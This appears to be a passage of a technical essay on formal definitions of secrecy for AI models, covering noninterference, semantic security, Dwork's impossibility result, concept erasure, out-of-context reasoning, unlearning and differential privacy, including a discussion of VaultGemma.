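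Laud's definition covers a program that runs once and stops. A chatbot is closer to the systems in Backes and Pfitzmann (2005), *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference*, which exchange messages with several users over time. In all three versions of their definition, one user receives a random bit and deliberately tries to pass it through the system to another user, who must guess it. Perfect noninterference requires that the guess be correct with probability at most ½. The statistical version lets the probability exceed ½ by a small amount. The computational version requires that excess to be negligible and limits everyone to polynomial time.

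Backes and Pfitzmann also prove that noninterference carries over from an ideal system to a real one whose users can't tell the two apart. A designer can then prove security for a simple specification and separately show that the cryptographic implementation behaves like it. *Cryptographically sound implementations for typed information flow security* (2008) similarly connects noninterference for probabilistic programs to standard assumptions about ciphers.

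### What a trained network lacks

These proofs use three things that a trained network doesn't have: a security parameter, a key and a hard problem.

"Negligible" describes how a quantity behaves as *k* grows, so the term doesn't apply to a single trained network, whose size is fixed. Reyzin notes that one can instead state security for a particular *k*. For a network, the bound would be that no observer who runs for at most *t* steps and asks at most *q* questions wins the game with probability above ½ + δ. For the secret-digit assistant, δ is 1/18 when *q* = 1 and about 0.45 when *q* = 20. A cryptographer who finds such a bound too weak can lengthen the key, but a developer has no equivalent setting that makes a finished network reveal less without making it less useful.

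Encryption can be both useful and secret because the key lets the intended reader understand a ciphertext that is useless to everyone else. An assistant answers in plain text, and the customer it is meant to help may also be trying to extract the secret. If a colleague asks whether the assistant's owner is free on Thursday at three, a correct answer lets the colleague win the game by distinguishing two calendars that differ at that hour. Semantic security therefore forbids this answer, just as noninterference does. A password could separate the owner from strangers by controlling who gets the answer, but anyone who sees the answer can still read it.

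A cipher's security proof also rests on a problem that people have long tried and failed to solve, such as recognizing squares modulo *N*. Nobody has shown that extracting a PIN from a chatbot would solve any such problem, so fifty failed attacks are evidence only about those fifty attacks. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall that early modern cryptography was in the same position, when designers supported ciphers with heuristic arguments and people trusted them until someone found an attack.

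For a secret in the context, limiting the observer's computing power often makes no difference. The observer in the game knows both candidates. If it also has the weights and knows the rest of the context, it can calculate the probability of the answers under each candidate and choose the likelier one. This takes two runs of the model over the conversation, and no other method does better. For a fixed list of prompts, a bound of δ against this observer therefore requires a total variation distance of at most 2δ between the two distributions of transcripts, which is approximate noninterference.

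Computation can still matter in a few ways. Finding revealing prompts may take the observer a long search. If the model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written, which is much harder to calculate. The context might also hold something else the observer doesn't know, such as a key the model uses to encrypt part of its answer.

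### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues have tried to define AI systems formally, as cryptographers define ciphers. They describe a system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that produces a result from a prompt, a context and the model. A predicate φ holds when the combination of prompt, context and result is correct, useful and harmless. The system is *p*-complete if φ holds with probability at least *p* for prompts and contexts that any efficient algorithm chooses without seeing the model. In the security game, an adversary wins by making φ fail. Depending on the version, the adversary may be able to see the weights, query the model, tamper with the training data or write part of the context.

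They propose protecting confidential user data by having φ reject results that leak it. That would catch an answer that contains a PIN, but φ checks one result at a time, and secrecy is a hyperproperty. When the secret-digit assistant answers 4, whether that leaks anything depends on how often it would have given the same answer with other secrets, so a predicate on single results cannot express the leak.

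For training data, Villa and colleagues use a game from Salem and colleagues' survey. An adversary supplies *n* − 1 training records and two candidates for the last one. The developer trains on one of the candidates, chosen by a coin flip, and the adversary inspects the model and guesses which. Villa and colleagues prove that if no adversary is right with probability above ½ + ε, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs satisfies

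*p* ≤ ½ + *n*ε

where *p* is its completeness, in effect its accuracy. If ε is negligible, the classifier is hardly better than a coin flip.

The proof takes *n* labeled pictures and swaps the labels one picture at a time. Each swap changes one record, so it can change the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε, and all *n* swaps together change it by at most 2*n*ε. By the end, every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "cat". An algorithm that treats the two words alike must learn this reversed task equally well, so the probability of its original answer must fall from *p* to 1 − *p*. The difference, 2*p* − 1, is therefore at most 2*n*ε. This is a quantitative form of the argument that noninterference for every record prevents learning.

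The conflict disappears when some of the assumptions change:

- **The size of ε.** With 10,000 pictures, an ε of one in a million limits accuracy to 0.51. An ε of 0.001 gives a limit of 10.5, which is no limit at all. The bound says something only if ε is below 1/(2*n*), here 0.00005. Cryptographers expect far smaller values than that, but a weaker guarantee can still be worth having.
- **The other records.** The adversary chooses them, and the proof needs this freedom because its intermediate datasets are partly mislabeled. If the guarantee had to hold only for realistic data, the chain of swaps would break.
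- **What the learner already knows.** The proof has one round of training and an algorithm for which "cat" and "dog" are arbitrary symbols. A network that has already learned from public captions knows what the words mean, so it might classify well even if the confidential pictures taught it nothing.

The game also protects every record, which Villa and colleagues call overkill. They suggest that developers treat confidential records differently in training, leave them out, or filter the results, but someone must first identify those records. The theorem thus rules out cryptographic secrecy for all the training data of a learner that starts from nothing. It does not apply to a secret in the context or to one record that the developer leaves out.

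### Weaker observers

Because nobody can prove that a network resists every efficient observer, some researchers consider smaller classes of observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, let *V* be the set of methods that an observer can use to predict a secret. In the notation used here, with *R* for what the observer sees and X for the secret, the *usable information* is

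*I*<sub>*V*</sub>(*R* → X) = *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(X) − *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(X | *R*)

*H*<sub>*V*</sub>(X) is the smallest average surprise that any method in *V* achieves without seeing *R*, and *H*<sub>*V*</sub>(X | *R*) is the smallest when the method sees *R*. Surprise is −log of the probability the method gave to the true value. If *V* contains every possible method, the difference is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the secret-digit assistant, the mutual information is log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, for one answer. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message can contain complete information about an opponent's plans, but its usable information is close to zero if no method in *V* can decrypt it.

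A tester can estimate usable information from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for *N* samples, if *V* is not too rich and its methods avoid extreme probabilities. Shannon's measure, by contrast, is hard to estimate when the data has many dimensions.

But processing the output can create usable information. Decrypted text, for example, is far more useful to a human reader than the ciphertext, though it contains nothing new in Shannon's sense. An observer outside *V* could process a model's output and pass the result to someone inside *V*, who could then read the secret. Noninterference still holds after any processing, and semantic security after any efficient processing, but a guarantee for a small *V* may fail after even a simple rearrangement of the data.

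*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the measure to how much a network's internal activity adds to a baseline the observer already has. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version that scores one case at a time, with a negative score when a prediction would have been better without the input.

The best-developed guarantee of this kind concerns linear predictors, which multiply each number in a network's internal activity by a weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor of a concept, such as a person's gender, beats a constant guess if and only if the activity has the same average for every value of the concept. The paper measures performance by the expected value of a convex loss, a class that includes most of the standard penalties for wrong predictions. For such a loss, a linear predictor does no better on the individual cases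 than it would if each were replaced by the average of its group. If the group averages are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every case, which is a constant guess.

They also give a formula that makes the averages equal while keeping the mean squared change as small as possible. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, deletes the directions correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it deletes at most one direction.

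An internal value can reveal a secret bit even if its average is the same for both values of the bit. Suppose the value is always 0 when the bit is 1. When the bit is 0, the value is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds, but anyone who checks whether the value is 0 learns the bit. Ranking cases by the value also gives better than chance results. Given one case of each kind, guessing that the lower value belongs to bit 0 is right two times in three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes this gap between the guarantee and measures based on ranking. It also studies a different condition, which applies separately within each group of cases for a given task. Averages that are equal overall can still differ within such a group.

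SPLINCE adapts the method to preserve the correlation between the network's activity and its task while still removing the linear trace of a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE and SPLINCE from a common framework. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a generative model by removing a concept's direction from its activity is a special case of LEACE when the data is already centered and rescaled. Other methods aim to make the activity fully statistically independent of the concept. If they succeeded, no observer could learn anything about the concept from the activity.

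Linear erasure limits what a linear classifier can extract from a network's activity. The rest of the network can still use that activity in nonlinear ways, and a person reading its answers can draw nonlinear inferences from them, so linear erasure alone can't guarantee that a model does not reveal X.

### Released weights and the limits of obfuscation

A developer who publishes a model's weights may hope that they reveal no more than the model's answers do. A procedure that cryptographers call a virtual black-box *obfuscator* would ensure this for any program. It would rewrite the program so that the new version behaves identically, but anything an efficient observer can learn from the new code, a simulator can compute just by running the program on inputs of its choice. This is semantic security with the code in place of the ciphertext, except that the simulator can query the program.

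Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program, as *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) recounts. Their main idea uses two programs and two long random passwords, α and β. Program *C* returns β if its input is α and returns 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as its input and returns 1 if that program turns α into β. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed *C* to *D* and get a 1. To someone who can only query them, *C* looks like a program that always returns 0, and getting a 1 from *D* would require writing a program that turns α into β without knowing either password. Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program whose code always reveals something that its answers do not.

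The result rules out a general procedure for making any model's weights as safe to publish as its answers. It does not show that every program's code leaks more than its behavior, because the counterexample was built for the proof. Goldwasser and Rothblum report that later work found more cases where obfuscation is impossible, as well as some programs that can be obfuscated. Their own weaker standard, best-possible obfuscation, requires only that the code leak no more than any other program of similar size that does the same thing. The result also does not imply that a particular secret is recoverable from particular weights. For example, the encrypted memo and a record that had no influence on training are not recoverable.

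Ordinary training is not obfuscation either, even though nobody can understand a network just by reading its weights. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier recognized some answers that the models had not produced, so access to the weights can reveal more than a large number of queries. A perfect obfuscator would ensure that white-box observers learn no more than black-box ones, but it would not protect a secret that the model's answers reveal. An obfuscated copy of the secret-digit assistant would still lose the game with probability about 0.95 after twenty questions.

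## What the observer already knows or can work out

Semantic security allows for an observer who already knows something about the message, because the simulator gets the same side information. A good cipher meets that standard whatever the side information is, but a database or language model that gives useful answers cannot, because an observer who knows the right outside fact can work out the secret from an otherwise harmless answer.

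### Dalenius's goal for databases

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure for agencies that publish statistics about people. A release discloses something if it lets anyone determine a person's value for some characteristic "more accurately than is possible without access" to the statistics (quoted in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, 2017). Most researchers cite a paraphrase, which *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) attributes to the cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor: access to a database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it.

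The goal closely resembles semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined for ciphers five years later. Both compare an observer who sees the output with one who has the same information except the output. Dalenius did not expect agencies to achieve the goal, because he thought eliminating disclosure was not feasible and would unreasonably restrict which statistics they could publish.

### Dwork's impossibility argument

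Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal against every observer. In her example, Terry Gross's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, the observer learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. Someone with the same hint but no access to the database learns much less. Gross need not be Lithuanian or have a record in the database.

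The general argument, which Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give in full, has three premises:

- **The output is useful.** Users can learn from it the answers to a list of questions, written *w*, that they could not have predicted.
- **There is something to protect.** Almost every possible database contains some secret *y* that an observer without outside hints has little chance of guessing, even with the output.
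- **The observer may know anything else.** The guarantee has to hold for every piece of side information *z*, including one that depends on the contents of the database. The simulator gets *z* too, but not the output.

From these premises, Dwork constructs a hint that is useless alone but reveals the secret when combined with the output. Suppose the secret is a four-digit number in a patient's record, 4821, and the hospital publishes its yearly count of visits, which ends in 7730. Someone who knows both numbers adds them and tells the observer the last four digits of the sum, 2551. If every ending of the count is equally likely, then so is every value of the hint, whatever the patient's number is, so the hint alone reveals nothing about that number. But an observer who also reads the published count can subtract 7730 from 2551, add 10000 because the result is negative, and get 4821.

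Real statistics are not uniformly random, so the proof uses a *randomness extractor*, a function that turns a long, partly unpredictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniform. The extractor produces a string *r* from *w* and a random seed *s*. The hint is *z* = (*s*, *y* ⊕ *r*), where ⊕ flips each bit of *y* for which the matching bit of *r* is 1. The observer learns *w* from the output, recomputes *r* and recovers *y*. The simulator has only *z*, in which *r* hides *y* almost perfectly. Dwork and Naor prove that the observer's probability of success exceeds the simulator's by at least

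1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>)

Here γ is the probability that the database contains no secret of the required kind, μ is an upper bound on the chance of guessing such a secret from the output without a hint, ε measures how far *r* is from uniform, and ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. If ℓ is 20 and each of the other three is 0.001, the difference is about 0.997.

Adding noise to the output does not prevent this. The person composing the hint may not know exactly which noisy answers the observer will see, but can include an extra string that lets anyone with roughly the right answers recover the same *r*. Limiting the observer's computing power doesn't help either, because the attack takes little computation whenever the secret is easy to find in the database. The attack does require the output to be unpredictable enough. In the version without noise, the proof requires *w* to have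 at least three times as many unpredictable bits as the secret, plus a margin, so it does not show that one yes-or-no answer could let the observer recover a whole PIN from the hint.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and the theorem does not show that ordinary observers hold a damaging hint. But ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. In lecture slides from Purdue University (2023), an observer who knows that Terry smokes reads a published finding that smokers are much more likely to get lung cancer and concludes that Terry's risk is high. Whether this violates Terry's privacy is debatable, since the study would have found the same link without Terry's record. Dwork replaced Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which limits only how much a person's own record can change the output.

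### Why encryption escapes the argument

Encryption does not satisfy the first premise, because an eavesdropper learns nothing from a ciphertext that could serve as *w*. Even someone who knows the message can't predict which random-looking ciphertext the sender will produce, so they can't prepare a hint that the eavesdropper could decode using the ciphertext.

The intended recipient, however, is in the same position as a database user. If the message is the average height of Lithuanian women, a recipient who has heard the remark about Terry Gross learns her height by decrypting the message. Semantic security does not prevent this because it protects the message only from people without the key. As Dwork points out, a database has no key to separate the user from the adversary, because they are the same person.

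### Permitted answers and public knowledge

A language model's users may also know something that lets them work out a secret from a permitted answer. Suppose a company's assistant must keep Anna's salary secret but may tell staff the median salary of her colleagues. One colleague has heard Anna say that she earns exactly 500 a month more than that median. Any assistant that gives this colleague the median also lets them work out Anna's salary.

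The assistant may still satisfy noninterference, like the hospital assistant that explained what metformin is for. If it leaves Anna's row out of the calculation, her salary has no effect on the answer, but her remark lets the colleague infer her salary from it. The earlier result that noninterference leaves every observer's beliefs about the secret unchanged applies only when those beliefs do not link the secret to anything else the observer might learn from the answers.

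A developer can require that a model's answers not depend on the salary in Anna's row, but can't promise that no user will work out her salary. A promise about what users learn has to specify what they may already know. That is especially difficult for a general-purpose assistant, which gives unpredictable answers on thousands of subjects to people who can also search the web. If a secret follows from permitted answers and public knowledge, the developer can keep it from everyone only by withholding some of those answers or making them less informative.

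### Secrets that are fixed facts

The definitions discussed so far do not work well for secrets that could not easily have been different. For example, a developer may want a model not to reveal an unpublished proof or a particular chemical formula. Unlike a salary, a mathematical theorem could not have been different, and a chemical formula could have been different only if much of chemistry had been too.

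Noninterference and semantic security both allow a model to print the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97. Noninterference compares the outputs for two possible values of the secret, but here there is only one. Semantic security requires that some simulator do as well as the observer without seeing the output, and a program that prints "89 and 97" does. Such a simulator also exists for a 600-digit number that nobody has factored, because some program prints its factors, even if nobody knows which one. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the factors anyway, and could derive a theorem from its axioms, so it would learn nothing new if the model printed either one.

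A developer could specify *alternative worlds* in which X has a different value. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) takes this approach to *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. It treats the answer to a question as a random variable *Y*. The trained weights θ depend on *Y*, and an unlearning method *U* removes the information fully if

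*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information. In other words, if the answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is noninterference with the answer as the secret and the unlearned weights as the output.

The definition depends on which worlds the developer includes. The paper notes that general knowledge often narrows down an answer. For example, anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can rule out that it is a million years old. If the worlds differ only in plausible founding dates, a model is allowed to keep that knowledge. But changing the founding date may also require changing the dates of the first meeting and the first director's appointment. If those dates vary along with *Y*, the model has to lose them too, but if they stay fixed, the worlds may be inconsistent. If the secret is a theorem, no consistent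 world can make it false.

Limiting the observer's computation works well when the secret is the prime factors of a large number. Cryptographers choose the primes at random, so other values were possible, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from their product. A single theorem or formula has neither advantage. The developer would need to know how long a capable person with a computer would take to find it, and that time shrinks as methods improve. The developer must also exclude programs that already contain the answer. Usable information has the same problem, since it is zero if the observer's set of methods includes one that already predicts X perfectly. This approach gives no guarantee against observers who are faster or better informed than the developer assumed.

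One can test whether people who use the model find X more often than people who use a similar model that lacks X. This comparison requires neither alternative values nor an estimate of difficulty, but someone has to build the other model and establish that it lacks X. A model passes if it helps no more than the other one, even if both help a great deal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried to produce models without certain knowledge related to biological threats by filtering their training data. Documents with at most two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the pretraining documents, passed without further review, and a trained classifier helped decide about the rest. Such a filter can remove documents about a subject, but documents about other subjects may still contain enough for a model to infer what is missing.

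### Facts that models infer from their training data

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines *out-of-context reasoning* as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when the steps do not appear in the model's context. This reasoning may happen inside the network while the model answers, or during training.

*Connecting the Dots* reports the early experiment in which a model learned from distances alone that an unnamed city was Paris. Five cities each got a random label, such as "City 50337", and 5,045 training records giving distances or directions to known cities at least 2,000 km away. The distances included noise so that a model could not simply match them to figures it had memorized. After training on the records, ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, named the right city for a label 56% of the time on average. They could also use this fact to answer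 other questions. When asked to pick a typical food of the place from a list that included foods of neighboring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

A filter that deleted every document mentioning Paris would have kept all 5,045 records about City 50337, the code name for Paris, because those records named only cities at least 2,000 km away. In another experiment, each record was a single flip of a biased coin, so no reviewer could have found the bias in any one record. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The models' estimates of the bias were often wrong, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had been trained on from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. This worked for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

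When the models were given up to 200 of the records in the prompt and couldn't write out their reasoning, they mostly failed to draw the inference. A developer therefore can't rule out an inference by showing a model the documents and checking whether it draws the conclusion. But these experiments used special datasets that repeated one kind of evidence thousands of times, and the models did poorly on harder structures, such as a mixture of two functions. The researchers thought models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way, since that would take much more complex reasoning.

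Later models combine facts better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions that require recalling one fact to find another, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding rubidium's atomic number to 1900. That number is 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the prize in 1937. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Greenblatt chose the questions so that guessing common answers would succeed less than 5% of the time.

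| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models did better when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which add nothing to the question but let the network do more computation before it answers. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that its figures are much too high, because the service may sometimes have hidden the model's reasoning. Users can't turn that reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. These questions test whether a model can combine facts it knows, not whether it can recover a deleted one.

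Other experiments have found much less of this ability. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks on artificial facts and asked two-step questions whose middle item appeared in no two-step training example. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost none. Zhang and Chen then built a new design that passes the middle item explicitly to a second round of processing. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model still recalled both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the middle item but its later layers often failed to use it. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La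 Malfa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* in training could judge *a* < *c*. Performance varied with task complexity.

The artificial facts may explain part of the disagreement. Greenblatt cites earlier work in which models were much worse at combining facts added by further training than facts from their original training. Inferences can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism of associating concepts produces both correct generalizations and false claims. An observer who can't check an inferred formula gains less from it than from one the model learned from a textbook.

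It matters little for secrecy whether a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. An observer can let the model reason in writing, or ask for each fact separately and combine them without the model's help.

### Deleting every statement of a fact

Deleting every sentence that states X therefore does not guarantee that the model won't know X. The same problem affects unlearning. In one case from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, an unlearning method made a model less certain that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, raising the entropy score from 0.41 to 1.21 (a higher score means less certainty). But the scores were still fairly low for the statements that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties (0.73) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.36). Anyone who gets both statements from the model can deduce the supposedly forgotten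 fact.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter requirement. Let *K* be the facts that the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed and *R* a set of rules of deduction. Unlearning is *deep* if nobody can use *R* to derive the target from the facts in *K* that are not in *U*, and *superficial* if it removes only the target. For example, deleting the fact that Ben is Clara's uncle does not hide it if the model still knows that Ben is David's brother and David is Clara's father. Removing either fact breaks this chain, but the developer also has to break every other chain that leads to the target, preferably while deleting as little as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as tracing the target backward to find which premises to remove.

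The guarantee covers only inferences that use the rules in *R*. Adding a rule that a sister's children are nieces and nephews may provide another way to infer who Clara's uncle is, and many useful inferences are only probable. In another example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a model retains that Bridgewater Township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, New Jersey. Those facts make it likely, but not certain, that Bridgewater is in the same county. If the secret is a theorem and *R* includes ordinary logic, the developer would have to remove enough axioms to block every proof of it.

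The same difficulty affects a comparison model trained without any statement of X. If that model infers X from the remaining documents and states it when asked, then requiring only that the real model reveal no more than the comparison model would allow the real model to state X too.

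## Comparing the model with one that never had the secret

A developer can't promise that nobody will work out a secret with the help of a useful model, but can promise that having the secret in the training data makes little difference. To judge this, we compare the real model with a *comparison model*, the one that would have resulted without the secret. Only what the real model adds to the comparison model counts as revealed. By this standard, publishing the average height of Lithuanian women reveals almost nothing about Terry Gross, because the average hardly depends on whether her record is in the database.

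Researchers have based definitions on this comparison for single training records, data that a developer must delete after training, and copyrighted works.

### Differential privacy

A training algorithm *T* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one record and every set *A* of possible models,

Pr[*T*(*S*) ∈ *A*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*T*(*S*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

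If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical. That is noninterference for every record, and this prevents the model from learning anything. A positive ε lets the record make any outcome more likely by a factor of up to e<sup>ε</sup>, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit.

Suppose one training record contains a random four-digit PIN. The comparison model is trained on the same data with that record blanked out, so an observer who sees only the comparison model guesses the PIN with probability 1/10,000. For each possible PIN, the probability that the observer names it after seeing the real model is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the probability after seeing the comparison model, plus δ. Averaged over all PINs, the probability of a correct guess is therefore at most e<sup>ε</sup>/10,000 + δ. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, that is about 7.4 in 10,000.

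This bound holds even if the observer has the weights, unlimited computing power and unlimited questions, because everything the observer does comes after training. If the secret is in the context instead, small leaks can add up across answers.

The same ε gives much less protection when the observer is choosing among few possibilities. If an observer thinks a record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, ε = 2 allows a correct guess with probability up to e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. A cryptographer would reject a cipher with that bound. But Villa and colleagues' theorem about the classifier for cats and dogs limits accuracy only when the observer's probability of guessing correctly is extremely close to ½, so a model can still learn under differential privacy at ε = 2.

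Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set out the standard way to train a network with this guarantee. Each step of training works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that record.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed length.
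4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the fixed length, and update the weights.

Each record can then shift the weights only slightly in one step, and the noise makes that shift hard to detect. The developer adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to get ε and δ.

### Secrets that appear in several records

The guarantee weakens quickly if several records contain the same secret. Blanking out a PIN that appears in five records takes five changes to the dataset, and each change can contribute a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, the bound on the probability of guessing the PIN is about 0.5% for two copies, 4% for three and 30% for four. For five copies the factor is e<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

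People often repeat secrets in ordinary text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie the news. If a developer removes all of Alice's messages, Bob's messages still mention the divorce. If the developer removes the whole conversation, Bob's conversation with Charlie remains, and Alice took no part in it. Many more people may share a secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Removing duplicates would not help much, because the journalists' messages shared a subject but not their wording.

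The protection a guarantee gives therefore depends on what counts as one record. Brown and colleagues mention choices ranging from a single word to everything that one person wrote. If a record is a sentence, the guarantee might protect a password but not Alice's divorce. If it is everything one person wrote, the 300 journalists still supply 300 records. Limiting their joint influence to a factor of e² would require an ε of 2/300, or about 0.007, per record, which would take far more noise. Brown and colleagues also doubt that a secret stops being sensitive once a fixed number of people know it. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors explicitly intended for the public.

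In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, then the largest language model with public weights trained entirely with differential privacy. In a Google talk in June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still used it as evidence that the method works at production scale. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion parameters and its training satisfied ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's team split long documents into several sequences and could include a document up to seven times. The guarantee counts each repeat as a separate record, so for a PIN in a document that appears seven times the factor would be at least e<sup>14</sup>, or about 1.2 million.

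The guarantee has a large cost in quality. These are scores in percent for VaultGemma, for a recent Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and for a somewhat larger OpenAI model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
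| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google's team estimates that private training now produces models about as good as those ordinary training produced five years earlier. Performance drops most on trivia. This is expected because an obscure fact may appear in only a few sequences, and private training limits what the model can learn from each.

A developer can avoid much of this disadvantage by first training a model in the ordinary way, then using differential privacy only for further training on confidential data. But the guarantee then covers only the confidential data. As the VaultGemma report points out, the model may already have memorized personal information from its earlier training, and later training with differential privacy does not remove it.

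The team also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested VaultGemma on passages that were probably repeated in its training data. That data is not public, so they used about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained by a similar recipe without differential privacy.

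Some of these completions may be good guesses, since models can complete passages absent from their training data. But even if VaultGemma memorized all of them, that would not violate its guarantee, which sets no useful limit on memorizing text that appears five times in the training data. As Sinha and McKenna explained in *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's announcement of the model, VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

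A developer who knows where the secrets are can protect all copies of each one together. Ganesh and colleagues describe a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own code and wants to keep one team's algorithms from other employees. The company lists its secrets and, for each one, marks every file that contains it. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ only in the content of one secret, however many files it appears in. For each secret the company chooses two numbers, *p* and *r*. If an observer gives every possible value of the secret a probability of at most *p* before seeing the model, the observer must not be able to guess the secret with probability above *r* after seeing it.

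This definition states the limit on guessing directly, and a valuable algorithm can have a stricter limit than a routine file. The definition lets employees learn that a secret exists and which files contain it. To meet the limits, Ganesh and colleagues adjust how often training uses each file, so that no secret comes up too often for the protection it needs. Compared with private training on the unadjusted dataset, this cut the necessary noise about eightfold and the loss on test data by about 7.5%. Someone still has to mark every file that contains a secret. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest part of using their definition, and they did not test ways of doing it.

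### Unlearning and the retrained model

Differential privacy has to be part of training from the start, whereas unlearning is applied to a finished model to remove the influence of part of its training data, perhaps because a patient has withdrawn consent. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the usual standard. Let *F* be the *forget set*, the data to remove, and let *U* be a procedure that turns the trained model θ into a new one. Unlearning is exact if *U*(θ, *F*) has the same distribution as *T*(*S* ∖ *F*), the result of training from scratch on everything except *F*. It is approximate if the two distributions are close, for instance if they satisfy the differential privacy inequality in both directions.

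Some simple methods can unlearn exactly. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example has the same effect as never having added it. For neural networks, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, know of no exact method that avoids retraining altogether. The usual approach is to save copies of the network during training, go back to one from before it saw anything in *F*, and continue without *F*. In the worst case, this takes as much computation as retraining from scratch.

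Brimhall and colleagues test cheaper methods with a game modeled on the one for ciphers:

1. The observer chooses a dataset. The developer trains a model on it and gives the observer the model and a full description of the training and unlearning methods.
2. The observer chooses a forget set.
3. The developer produces one model by unlearning and another by retraining without the forget set, and presents the two in random order. In the white-box version the observer gets the weights, and in the black-box version the observer can only send queries.
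4. The observer guesses which model is which.

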